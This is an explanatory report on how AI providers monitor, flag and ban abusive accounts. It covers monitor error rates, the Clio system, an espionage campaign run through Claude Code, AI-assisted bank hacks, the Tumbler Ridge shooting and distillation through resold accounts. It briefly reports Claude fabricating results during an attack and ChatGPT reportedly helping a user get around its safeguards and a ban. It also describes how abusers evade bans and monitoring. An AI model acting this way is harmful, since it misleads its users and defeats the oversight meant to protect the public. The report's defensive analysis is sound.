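A second check can greatly improve precision. Suppose 80% of the flagged abusive accounts fail it, along with 5% of the flagged innocent ones. That leaves 72 abusive and 50 innocent accounts, a precision of about 59%. But the provider now misses 28 of the 100 abusive accounts, instead of 10. The second check also has to use different evidence from the first, because an honest security researcher flagged by one monitor may be flagged by another for the same reason. If 30% of the flagged innocent accounts failed the second check, 300 would remain and the precision would be only 19%.

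Error rates in published tests are often much higher than 0.1%. If the clustering monitor performed on these million accounts as it did with 100 harmless conversations per attack, the provider would flag about 66 abusive accounts and 14,700 innocent ones, so fewer than one flag in 200 would be correct. The comparison is rough because the study counted attacks and conversations instead of accounts, but an error rate of 1.5% is far too high for automatic bans.

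Data from real use are scarce. *ADR* (2026) describes a security system that monitors AI agents inside a company. Analysts judged 34% of its alerts correct and 49% false. The other 17% accurately flagged harmless activity, mostly by the company's own security testers. A company running a public AI service would probably find it harder to reach even this precision, because it knows less about its users than an employer knows about its employees, and most of those users have nothing to do with security.

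### Finding patterns without reading everything

People can't read millions of conversations a day, and most users wouldn't want them to. Anthropic developed a system called Clio to find patterns in them (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). A model first summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. Software then groups similar summaries, and another model writes a title and description for each group. Staff can browse these groups from broad topics down to narrow ones. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

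When Anthropic uses Clio for general research, the system discards groups that contain too few accounts, and a model removes any description that still includes private information. For safety investigations, Anthropic switches off both protections and can trace the results back to individual accounts. It needs to identify accounts to ban them, but users' privacy then depends more on which employees can see the results. Anthropic limits access to a small number of authorised staff.

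In one case, Clio found many accounts being used to request search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were coordinated and removed them. Anthropic doesn't automatically ban accounts based only on Clio's groups. It also uses Clio to find mistakes in its other safety filters, which had wrongly flagged advice on job applications, security-related programming questions and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures.

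Clio works best on behaviour that many conversations share. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that it can miss a single case of extreme misuse, so it is better suited to finding a spam network than one person working carefully on a weapon. It also excludes trusted organisations with zero-data-retention agreements.

The summaries may reveal more than Anthropic intends. The company now calls the system Anthropic Insights, and in August 2026 it presented a pilot that let outside researchers study Claude's usage data. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of the system containing invented medical conversations. Knowing only a person's age, gender and one symptom, they recovered the medical history from up to 65% of these conversations, with almost no wrong answers. The share fell when the system analysed more conversations at once. Anthropic reported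 that outside auditors could not identify any users, but Annamalai and colleagues argue that the audit didn't consider an attacker with the abilities assumed in their study.

How much data a provider must keep depends on the kind of monitoring. A suspicion score needs only one number per account, while the method that judges a user's history needs up to 30 requests from each user. Clustering needs suspicious material from many accounts at once. Human reviewers and people deciding appeals usually need the conversations themselves.

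Deleting records on a schedule can have the same effect as splitting a task between accounts. Suppose the provider in the earlier example deletes everything after 30 days, including each old request's contribution to the score. If someone spreads the 200 requests evenly over 150 days, only 40 fall within any 30-day period, and the score never rises above 4. The provider could delete the text after 30 days but keep the score for a year, which would restore detection and store much less about each person than keeping the text that long. But if an honest user's score slowly reached 5 over that year, the provider would still have the text of only about four of the 50 requests behind it, too few to settle an appeal.

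## What providers' reports on banned accounts show

Researchers invented most of the attacks in these tests of monitoring. Outsiders depend largely on disruption reports for evidence about real misuse. In these reports, a provider describes abuse it found and accounts it closed. The best known is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). It describes a group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 and believes was sponsored by the Chinese state.

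### The GTG-1002 campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that the group was using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to attack about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the break-ins succeeded. It estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main decisions, such as which data to steal.

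Each task looked legitimate in isolation, so Claude's training to refuse harmful requests didn't stop the campaign. Anthropic eventually detected it because the activity went on for so long, which supports judging accounts by their conduct over time. But a provider may have little time to act. At its peak the group sent thousands of requests, often several per second. At two requests per second, an agent would get through the 100 requests in Redwood Research's example in 50 seconds. A human reviewer could hardly begin to assess the account in that time, so only an automatic block would be fast enough.

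After detecting the campaign, Anthropic investigated for ten days. It banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It published its findings in November but has not disclosed when the campaign began or how many accounts it banned, so outsiders can't work out how long the attackers had before the first ban. Some of Claude's work continued across several days, which gives only a lower limit on that time.

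In one example from the report, Claude took between one and four hours to find and exploit a flaw, and its human operator spent between two and ten minutes. An account that stayed open for the whole ten-day investigation could have repeated this 60 times, even at four hours each. But banning the first account immediately might have alerted the attackers before Anthropic had found their other accounts or identified the victims.

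The bans didn't necessarily end the intrusions either. Anthropic found signs that the group had given other teams its access to victims' networks, and those teams could carry on without Claude. A quick warning may help a breached organisation more than a ban does.

Several outside experts doubted that Claude had done as much as Anthropic reported. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, told Ars Technica he didn't believe that attackers could get models to do things nobody else could. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that the report lacked indicators of compromise, the network addresses and file signatures that would let other organisations check whether the same group had attacked them. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the company of scaring people to get open models regulated out of existence.

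Anthropic's own account partly supports the sceptics. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting stolen passwords that didn't work. Anthropic also had to correct its public summary, which first gave the peak rate as thousands of requests per second. These objections mainly concern how autonomous and novel the campaign was, and they cast much less doubt on the claim that Anthropic found and closed accounts involved in real break-ins. Only Anthropic has the full logs, so outsiders can't settle either question.

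### What Anthropic disclosed in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They range from espionage and fraud to propaganda and weapons development. Malpedia, an online catalogue of malware research, lists 37 group labels from the report, and the report describes at least two more groups. The table compares five of the report's cases with GTG-1002. A dash means that Anthropic didn't disclose the information.

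| Case | Accounts closed | Time before the ban | Source of the lead | Harm before the ban | Actor returned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, Chinese espionage | — | — | Anthropic's monitoring | A handful of break-ins among about 30 targets | — |
| GTG-20006, Russian espionage | — | — | — | Mail stolen from at least eight organisations, and over 300,000 national identity records | — |
| GTG-10007, espionage by Chinese speakers | — | — | — | About 50 targets; theft of student and citizen records | — |
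| GTG-50014, theft and extortion | — | About three weeks on one stolen key | — | Over a terabyte of data from one company alone | — |
| GTG-50029, a lone hacktivist | — | A month on stolen keys | — | Break-ins at 14 or more of 42 targets | — |
| GTG-04001, Russian propaganda in Africa | One, plus its organisation | — | Tip from outside investigators | Daily radio broadcasts | — |

Anthropic discloses most about the harm and least about what happened after the ban. It added monitoring to catch some of the banned groups if they came back, but hasn't reported whether any did. Readers therefore can't tell whether a ban stopped a group or only delayed it briefly.

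A ban that a provider calls early can still come after much of the work has been done. Anthropic reports that it disrupted one propaganda network early, before the network had built a real audience. Audience is what matters most with propaganda, so the ban was early in that respect. But the network's roughly 70 fake news sites, which Anthropic traced to a French advertising agency, were registered by the agency in mid-2025. The report covers disruptions from December onwards, so the ban probably came at least three months after the sites were registered. The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages.

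A delay of weeks is more serious with computer break-ins. In the GTG-50014 case, criminals went from one stolen developer credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours, and they used an AI key for about three weeks.

Stolen keys also limit what bans can do. The hacktivist ran the whole campaign on other people's keys, so closing the accounts those keys belonged to would have punished the victims of the theft. The provider can cancel a stolen key instead, but the thief may have others, and the hacktivist had built a tool that rotated between keys.

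The report contains some evidence that access tiers work. A Russian-speaking group, GTG-50020, tried more than a dozen ways to reach a Claude model that Anthropic hadn't released. It attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days and stole some of their keys, but never got access to the model. Anthropic also found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models. This is limited evidence, because few people had Mythos and the public could use Fable for only about two of the nine months. The report would also omit any misuse that Anthropic failed to detect.

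Other companies' reports are hard to combine with Anthropic's because each company counts something different. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024. Google reported in January 2025 that state-backed groups from more than 20 countries had used its Gemini model. The number of accounts in a network and the number of hacking groups in a country can both vary widely. Some cases also appear in more than one company's announcements. In February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI jointly announced that they had closed the accounts of five state-linked groups, so adding up the two companies' announcements would count those groups twice. None of these totals show how many abusers a company missed.

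### The attacks on South Korean banks

Investigators sometimes discover AI misuse by examining the attacker's activity. In September 2025, *North Korean hackers used ChatGPT to help forge deepfake ID* (Lee, 2025) reported that suspected state hackers had made a fake military identity document with ChatGPT and used it against a South Korean target. The South Korean security company Genians, not OpenAI, had made the case public.

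A much larger case followed a year later and first came to light on 30 September. Smalley (2026), in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*, reported on 6 October that hackers had exposed the data of at least 68,000 people at seven or more financial institutions. Moon (2026), in *AI gave the hacker the tools, weak security opened the door*, reported that by 22 October regulators had confirmed incidents at 16 financial companies and put the number of people affected at roughly 100,000. The incidents may not all be the work of one attacker.

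The security company CrowdStrike published its findings on 7 October in *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026). It had traced the attacks to a server where the attacker had left folders open to anyone, and from there to a second server. The second server held Claude Code session histories and settings for ARTEX, an open-source penetration-testing agent that relies on an external model.

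The attacker relied mainly on models other than Claude, although news reports emphasised Claude. Coker (2026), in *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks*, reports that ARTEX ran chiefly on DeepSeek v4.1-flash, and that the attacker used GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6 for some of the Claude Code sessions. Claude Code is a program that sends requests to a model, and a user can connect it to another company's model, in which case Anthropic may never see the requests.

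It is unclear how much Claude contributed. Claims Journal's *South Korean Banks Likely Hacked By China-Based Actor With AI Agent* (2026) reported CrowdStrike's finding that the attacker had asked Claude where criminals usually sell stolen Korean data. But Bot Mutiny's *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (2026) notes that the published findings don't identify the model used in the remaining sessions. Anthropic could probably clarify this from its records, but it didn't respond to reporters' requests for comment.

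A ban by DeepSeek might not have reached the attacker either. CrowdStrike thinks the attacker probably bought access to DeepSeek's model through a reseller, in which case DeepSeek would have seen only the reseller's account.

Adam Meyers, who leads the CrowdStrike team, described the attacker as relatively unskilled. When Moon asked what the AI had made possible, he answered, "All of it." He also blamed the victims' poor security, since several break-ins came through supporting systems, used by employees or loan brokers, which the banks may not have tested. ARTEX's developer has since stopped publishing its source code, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese developer makes Artex AI agent closed-source after South Korean bank hack* (2026). This won't disable the copies people have already downloaded.

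### When abusers go elsewhere

The South Korean attacks fit a wider pattern. On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the agency attributed the lower cost of attacks largely to freely available hacking frameworks, combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". ARTEX was the framework attracting most attention. The agency added that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, and that the tools did not let them do anything a typical attacker couldn't already do. Johnson (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* that security companies were seeing a similar rise.

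Cheap access through open models and resellers weakens bans. An open model on the user's own computer requires no account, and someone who buys from a reseller may lose access only until the reseller opens another account. OECD's *North Korean Hacking Group Uses AI Tools to Automate Cyberattacks* (2026) summarises a finding by Genians that the group Kimsuky had installed AI tools locally to automate attacks and analyse stolen data. The security company Rapid7 found that the operator of a phishing campaign had changed AI providers when one model became less compliant.

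A provider that drives abusers away may make their work slower or more expensive, which is a real benefit. But its own records will show the abuse ending whether they gave up or moved to a competitor.

### Why a count of bans is ambiguous

A rise in the number of abusive accounts a provider bans doesn't show whether its service has become safer, because that number depends on both how many abusive accounts there are and what share the provider detects. Suppose a provider has 10,000 abusive accounts in one year and detects 20% of them. It bans 2,000 and misses 8,000. The next year it bans 4,000. If abuse has doubled and detection hasn't changed, it now misses 16,000. If detection has doubled and abuse hasn't changed, it misses 6,000.

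Mistaken bans and returning users inflate the count, making it even less informative. A spammer who opens five accounts in turn adds five bans, so a provider whose bans are easy to evade will report more of them than one whose bans keep people out. A falling count is also hard to interpret, because it may reflect successful deterrence, weaker monitoring or users moving to open models.

### Estimating the accounts nobody found

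A provider with two separate ways of finding abuse can roughly estimate how much goes undetected using capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then check what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose a provider's internal monitoring finds 60 abusive accounts in a month. Tips from outside researchers, victims and the police identify 30, and 15 accounts appear on both lists. Monitoring therefore found half of the accounts in the tips. If it found half of all abusive accounts too, its 60 imply a total of 120:

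60 × 30 / 15 = 120

The two lists together contain 60 + 30 − 15 = 75 different accounts, which leaves 45 of the estimated 120 that nobody found. With such small numbers, chance error alone means the true total could be anywhere from about 85 to 150.

A more serious problem is that the calculation assumes the lists are independent, meaning that an account on one list is no more or less likely to be on the other. Real lists rarely are. A careless abuser who sends thousands of requests and leaves traces on victims' computers is more likely to end up on both, while a careful one may appear on neither. Providers also learn from tips. After the tip about Russian propaganda in Africa, Anthropic built automatic detectors for similar operations, which made its monitoring better at finding the kind of account that outsiders report. Both effects make the overlap too large and the estimated total too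 small.

The error can be enormous. Suppose the provider really has 40 conspicuous abusive accounts and 320 quiet ones:

| | Conspicuous | Quiet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive accounts | 40 | 320 | 360 |
| Found by monitoring | 28 | 32 | 60 |
| Found through tips | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| On both lists | 14 | 1 | 15 |

The lists are independent within each group, and the provider again sees totals of 60, 30 and 15. It would still estimate that there are 120 abusive accounts and that it had missed 45 of them. In fact there are 360, and it had missed 285. The provider could get the right answer by estimating each group separately, but only if it could tell which accounts belonged to which group.

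The estimate can also be too high. If a provider closes a propagandist's account before anything appears online, outside researchers will never have a reason to report it, so the overlap will be too small. False accusations also inflate the estimate. If 10 of the 60 accounts on the internal list were innocent and none of those 10 appeared among the tips, the correct calculation would be 50 × 30 / 15, or 100.

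For abuse in general, the tendency to underestimate is probably stronger, because skilled abusers try to avoid everyone's attention. A provider could reasonably treat 120 as a rough minimum. Any total also leaves out people who use open models.

### What the reports are good for

Disruption reports are useful even without reliable rates. Unlike the report on GTG-1002, Anthropic's 2026 report gives indicators of compromise for several groups, which other organisations can use to check their own networks for the same attackers. Outsiders can also sometimes corroborate the findings. For example, in July 2026 Microsoft published its own research on a method of theft that Anthropic attributes to GTG-20006.

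The reports may also deter some abusers. An advertising agency that sells propaganda can replace a banned account more easily than it can replace clients who leave after reading about it in a report. Publicity probably matters much less to a state intelligence service.

These reports also make providers somewhat more accountable than they were in 2024, when Narayanan and Kapoor noted how little developers published. Anthropic has disclosed some unflattering facts, including that the hacktivist used stolen keys for a month.

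The main weakness of these reports is that each provider chooses its own examples. Anthropic says its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones, so readers can't use the proportion of spies in the report to estimate the proportion among all abusers. A provider could also leave out cases it discovered embarrassingly late, and a story about a model breaking into government networks can also advertise the model. The National (2026) quoted an X user who complained that the media repeat Anthropic's unverifiable claims without asking meaningful questions. The complaint is too sweeping, because outsiders can check the indicators, but it is fair about most of the other claims. No independent auditor has confirmed how Anthropic selected the cases or whether it left out worse ones.

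Better figures would help more than additional case studies. Anthropic publishes half-yearly totals of banned accounts and successful appeals on a separate transparency page. These totals would be more informative if Anthropic broke down the bans by type of harm and estimated how many people or organisations were behind them. Providers could also report what share of leads came from their own monitoring, and how many banned users they caught returning within a set period, such as 90 days.

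The time from an account's first abusive request to its ban would be especially valuable to know, although it can be measured only for accounts that are caught. A provider that bans half of its abusive accounts within a day and never finds the other half can truthfully report that every ban came within a day. The slowest cases matter as well as the typical one, because one account that lasts a month may do more damage than a hundred that last an hour.

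An auditor could test directly how much abuse the provider misses. The auditor could open 200 accounts, have testers use them for realistic but harmless imitations of abuse, and not tell the monitoring staff which accounts they are. If the provider caught 120, its detection rate on those accounts would be 60%. If it also banned 3,000 real abusers in the same period, it might have had about 5,000 real abusers in all. This would work only if the testers behaved like real abusers, including the careful ones. Unlike capture-recapture, the test would start from a known number of accounts to find. The auditor could also record how long each account lasted and whether the tester got back in after a ban.

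## The Tumbler Ridge shooting and a banned ChatGPT account

Providers rarely disclose what a user did after a ban, but one case became public because the user killed eight people. On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, aged 18, shot and killed her mother and brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at her former school before killing herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier without telling the police.

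### What OpenAI knew

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, that an automated system had detected the account in June 2025. Staff then reviewed it to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned her for "furtherance of violent activities", according to Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026). The company considered alerting the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), but decided that it had not seen "credible and imminent planning".

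The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that Van Rootselaar had described scenarios involving gun violence over several days and that about a dozen employees debated what to do. Some thought the posts pointed to real violence and urged the company's leaders to alert the Canadian police. The leaders decided against it.

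The plaintiffs in the lawsuits go further, claiming that two employees who reviewed the account saw a credible threat of serious physical harm and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities, according to *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026). British Columbia, which is also suing, alleges that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was among the leaders who overruled the safety staff. The province bases this claim on whistleblowers who spoke to the Journal, according to *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

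OpenAI discovered that Van Rootselaar had a second account only after her name became public, and then gave the account to the police. O'Leary did not say when she had opened it or whether any system had flagged it. In September and November the magazine Mother Jones published accounts of her conversations without naming its sources. It reported that ChatGPT had given her instructions for getting around its safeguards and advice about ammunition equipment. MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026) highlighted a further claim, that the chatbot had helped her avoid another ban. If these reports are accurate, both the ban and the model's refusals failed.

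More evidence should soon be available. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reported that a federal judge in California, Jacqueline Scott Corley, had ordered the release of most of the chat logs on 8 December. The order excludes conversations about weapons and explosives.

### What the ban did

The ban applied to only one account. OpenAI already had a system for detecting banned users who returned, but it did not detect her second account. An identity check might have linked the two. A new account also starts without a history, so a reviewer who had not read the June posts could have taken an alarming conversation for fiction.

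A ban can also prevent the provider from seeing what a dangerous person does next. If Van Rootselaar had switched to an open model on her own computer, OpenAI would have seen none of that use. American prosecutors have charged a man with conspiring in the attack. According to their complaint, the two discussed it on Discord between November 2025 and the day of the shooting. The alleged planning therefore began about five months after the ban, on a service OpenAI couldn't monitor.

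OpenAI could have left the account open, restricted what the model would answer, and kept monitoring it. That might have produced better evidence, but the company would have knowingly served someone it considered dangerous while secretly monitoring her. It would also have achieved little unless somebody acted on the evidence. In June 2025 OpenAI only banned the account, whereas Redwood Research's scheme pairs a permanent ban with a referral to the FBI, so that people who can investigate take over when the provider can no longer monitor the user.

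### How sure a provider should be

In June 2025, OpenAI's threshold for referring an account to law enforcement was a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. The attack came eight months later, so the account might not have met the imminence requirement even if every reviewer had been certain that the user intended violence.

Requiring a threat to be imminent makes sense when the provider can wait and is likely to see more evidence. But a ban cuts off that evidence, and the provider may not get another chance to judge the person, so it should arguably accept a lower degree of imminence when it is about to close an account.

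A lower threshold means more referrals of harmless people. Suppose reviewers examine 10,000 accounts a year for violent content, and ten of these users will later attack someone. The results of two referral rules might look like this:

| | Strict rule | Flexible rule |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts referred to police | 50 | 1,050 |
| Future attackers referred | 2 | 7 |
| Future attackers missed | 8 | 3 |
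| Other people referred | 48 | 1,043 |

Under the flexible rule, the provider finds five more attackers and refers 995 more people who would have hurt nobody, or 199 for each additional attacker. If the police can prevent one attack in five, the provider has to make about 1,000 extra referrals to prevent one attack. These numbers are invented, but a real provider also has to choose between missing more attackers and referring more harmless people.

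Many people would accept 1,000 police visits to prevent a school shooting, but some of the people visited will be novelists, angry teenagers or patients in a mental-health crisis, and some visits go badly. In June 2020 a police officer in New Brunswick shot dead Chantel Moore, a 26-year-old Indigenous woman, during a visit to check on her wellbeing. OpenAI told the Journal that it weighs the risk of violence against privacy and the distress that unnecessary police involvement can cause.

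A referral can also be useful when the provider isn't sure, because the police may know things that it doesn't. The Journal reported that officers had visited Van Rootselaar's home several times over mental-health concerns and had temporarily removed guns. Suppose that, judging from the chats alone, a user has a 1 in 1,000 chance of carrying out an attack, and that a police record like hers is 20 times as common among future attackers as among other flagged users. Together, the chats and the record raise the chance to about 2%, an estimate that neither the company nor the police could have reached alone.

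British Columbia makes a much stronger claim in its lawsuit, that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). That is possible, but the police already knew about the shooter's mental health and access to guns, and the attack still happened. A call would probably have improved the odds of preventing the attack, though nobody can say by how much.

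### What changed afterwards

Solomon summoned OpenAI's executives to Ottawa in February. Two days after the meeting, O'Leary wrote in her letter that OpenAI had made its referral criteria more flexible. A user may now meet them without discussing the target, means and timing of planned violence. Mental-health and behavioural experts help assess difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria, OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June.

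She also promised that OpenAI would give the Canadian police a direct point of contact, improve how it detects banned users who return, with priority for the most dangerous, and regularly review the thresholds in its automated systems. Those thresholds affect which accounts reach human reviewers, who can refer only the accounts they see.

OpenAI had begun working with outside experts on its criteria "several months" before the letter, which O'Leary sent 16 days after the shooting. Some of the changes were therefore probably under way before the attack. If OpenAI had already adopted the looser criteria and applied them to its recent bans, it might have reconsidered this account in time. O'Leary did not say whether OpenAI had re-examined any old cases. Re-examining them whenever the criteria change would take little work compared with reviewing new traffic, because staff have already identified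 the accounts.

The Logic reported that Canada's federal government had reconvened an expert panel on online harms and threatened legislation unless OpenAI changed its practices. In April Altman wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the authorities, according to Fortune (2026). British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient", The Next Web (2026) reported. In September Eby accused OpenAI of walking away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). The province's lawsuit seeks damages and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence.

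### When providers may tell the police

The main legal rules permit providers to report threats but don't generally require them to. The US Stored Communications Act restricts the disclosure of users' messages but allows it in emergencies involving a danger of death or serious injury. Canada's federal privacy law has a similar exception. By contrast, American law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material once they know about it, and banks must report suspicious transactions.

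Company policies mostly allow reporting but don't require it. The good-faith clause in Anthropic's July 2026 privacy policy lets the company report a user to prevent serious harm but doesn't require it to. Google's longstanding policy is to give information to government agencies when it reasonably believes this could prevent death or serious physical harm, and it lists school shootings as an example. In August 2025, OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police because conversations with ChatGPT are so private.

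These policies describe to users what a company may do with their conversations, but reviewers decide what action to take by applying internal criteria. OpenAI's criteria became much better known only because of the shooting.

### The privacy objection

People confide in chatbots partly because nobody seems to be listening. Some people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, for example, have violent thoughts that horrify them and that they don't want to act on. They need to describe these thoughts to get help. If they expect a visit from the police, they may keep quiet. A few people who are dangerous may also keep quiet, and miss a chance to be talked out of violence.

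Reporting users also gives private companies a policing role. An employee in California decides, without a judge, whether what a stranger in another country wrote justifies sending armed officers to their home. The user can't explain beforehand that they were writing a story. The company may also keep the user banned after the police clear them. In 2021 Google flagged photographs that a father had taken of his toddler for a doctor and closed his account. The police investigated and found no crime, but Google refused to restore the account.

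A legal duty to report could make these mistakes more common. Families can sue a company that failed to report a killer, whereas someone who receives a needless visit is unlikely to be compensated. A company facing dozens of lawsuits over one failure to report would have good reason to report almost everyone. Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, argued that companies should be more open about their safety practices rather than report more users to the police.

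Publishing how many referrals OpenAI makes to the police, and how many lead to further police action, would help outsiders judge whether its threshold for referral is sensible. O'Leary promised to work with the Canadian government on transparency about these referrals.

### The duty to warn in medicine

Doctors and therapists also depend on confidentiality, but many legal systems make an exception for dangerous patients. The best-known case began in 1969, when a patient at the University of California told his psychologist that he intended to kill a woman, whom the psychologist could identify. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him, but they soon let him go. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and two months later he killed her. In 1976 the California Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect a patient's intended victim, even if that means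 breaking confidentiality.

Mark Stacey, whose wife was killed at the school, relies on this duty in his case against OpenAI. According to McIntyre, Stacey argues that ChatGPT acted like a therapist for some users, including Van Rootselaar. OpenAI filed a motion on 18 November asking the court to dismiss all 41 lawsuits. It argued that neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist, and that the First Amendment, which guarantees free speech, protects conversations with chatbots.

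The medical rule is a good argument against absolute confidentiality. It gives less support to a broad duty to report alarming conversations, because therapists are trained, know their patients and have far fewer patients than ChatGPT has users. California law now limits a therapist's liability to cases where the patient has communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. In 1980 the state's highest court applied a similar limit to a county that had released a young offender who had threatened to kill some child in his neighbourhood. He killed a child within a day of his release, but the court found that the county had no duty to warn because he hadn't threatened a particular child.

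There is no public evidence that Van Rootselaar had named a victim to ChatGPT by June 2025. Unless the logs show that she had, even a licensed therapist in California might have had no duty to report her. The medical rule fits another lawsuit against OpenAI better, because the user's chats allegedly named people. A woman suing as Jane Doe says OpenAI deactivated her stalker's account after flagging it for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity but failed to warn the people he had named, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*. He evidently regained access later. In April 2026 OpenAI's lawyers agreed to suspend his account and take steps to stop him opening others, but did not commit to notifying other victims or working with the police, according to her *Ex Parte Application for TRO and OSC re Preliminary Injunction* (2026).

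It is also uncertain whether duties to warn save lives. In 2014 the economist Griffin Edwards compared American states and estimated that mandatory duties had increased homicides by about 5%. Patients may confide less when they know a therapist must report them, and therapists may avoid treating dangerous people. This is only one statistical study, and the effects could differ for chatbots, but it is a reason to be cautious about assuming that a stricter duty would make people safer.

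## Fake accounts and the resale of model access

Van Rootselaar got back into ChatGPT with one extra account, but companies that want a model's answers in bulk can use thousands. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and train their own models on its answers, a practice called distillation. By Anthropic's count, MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million, and DeepSeek, the best known of the three, for about 150,000, or less than 1%.

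Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the laboratories went through relays, unauthorised resellers that hide their customers from the provider by passing requests through accounts they control. One relay network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers.

Larger campaigns followed. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that, in a June letter to two senators, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of generating 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. In September Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba. At least 122 million of these were not in the June letter, either because they happened later or because Anthropic hadn't found them yet.

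At its peak, the Alibaba campaign produced nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, which is about 850 per account, or fewer than one a minute. A programmer with a busy coding agent might produce as many, so a rate limit strict enough to stop each of these accounts would also have stopped many honest customers.

### How Anthropic linked the accounts

In an example Anthropic gives of the prompts it saw, the user asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully. One such request is harmless, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability, look suspicious. The accounts that Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek also shared payment methods, had identical usage patterns and were active at coordinated times.

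This evidence links accounts to each other but doesn't identify who runs them. To name the companies, Anthropic relied partly on metadata, the technical information that accompanies a request. The metadata led to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The timing of the MiniMax traffic matched the company's public product plans. In some cases, other companies in the industry had seen the same actors on their own services.

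Relays make it harder to identify who is misusing a group of accounts. A card that pays for 500 accounts may belong to the relay, which may have hundreds of customers. Anthropic found that some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so attributing every request on those accounts to Alibaba would overstate its share. Anthropic hasn't published its logs, so outsiders can't check how it separated the customers.

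### Why bans did not end the traffic

When Anthropic closed accounts, the relays had others ready. Alibaba used one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, and when Anthropic banned them, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool. During its own campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

A ban can't recover the answers a laboratory has already collected. Suppose a laboratory wants 10 million exchanges and loses its accounts after 8 million. It can still train a model on those 8 million, and the model may be almost as good as one trained on all 10 million. Someone planning a crime also keeps the answers they received before a ban, but a plan that is only four fifths complete may be useless to them.

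In February Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, which fraudsters had been exploiting most. The Alibaba campaign described in Anthropic's letter began two months later and used about as many accounts as the three earlier campaigns combined, so the new checks evidently hadn't made accounts hard to get. Limiting a model to approved customers seems to have worked better. Anthropic saw no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which were both restricted in this way.

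### The September advisory and the Chinese replies

On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of distilling American models on an industrial scale since at least late 2024. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the agencies alleged Moonshot had distilled 18 American models, including Fable 5, and described distillation as the core of the six companies' development strategy.

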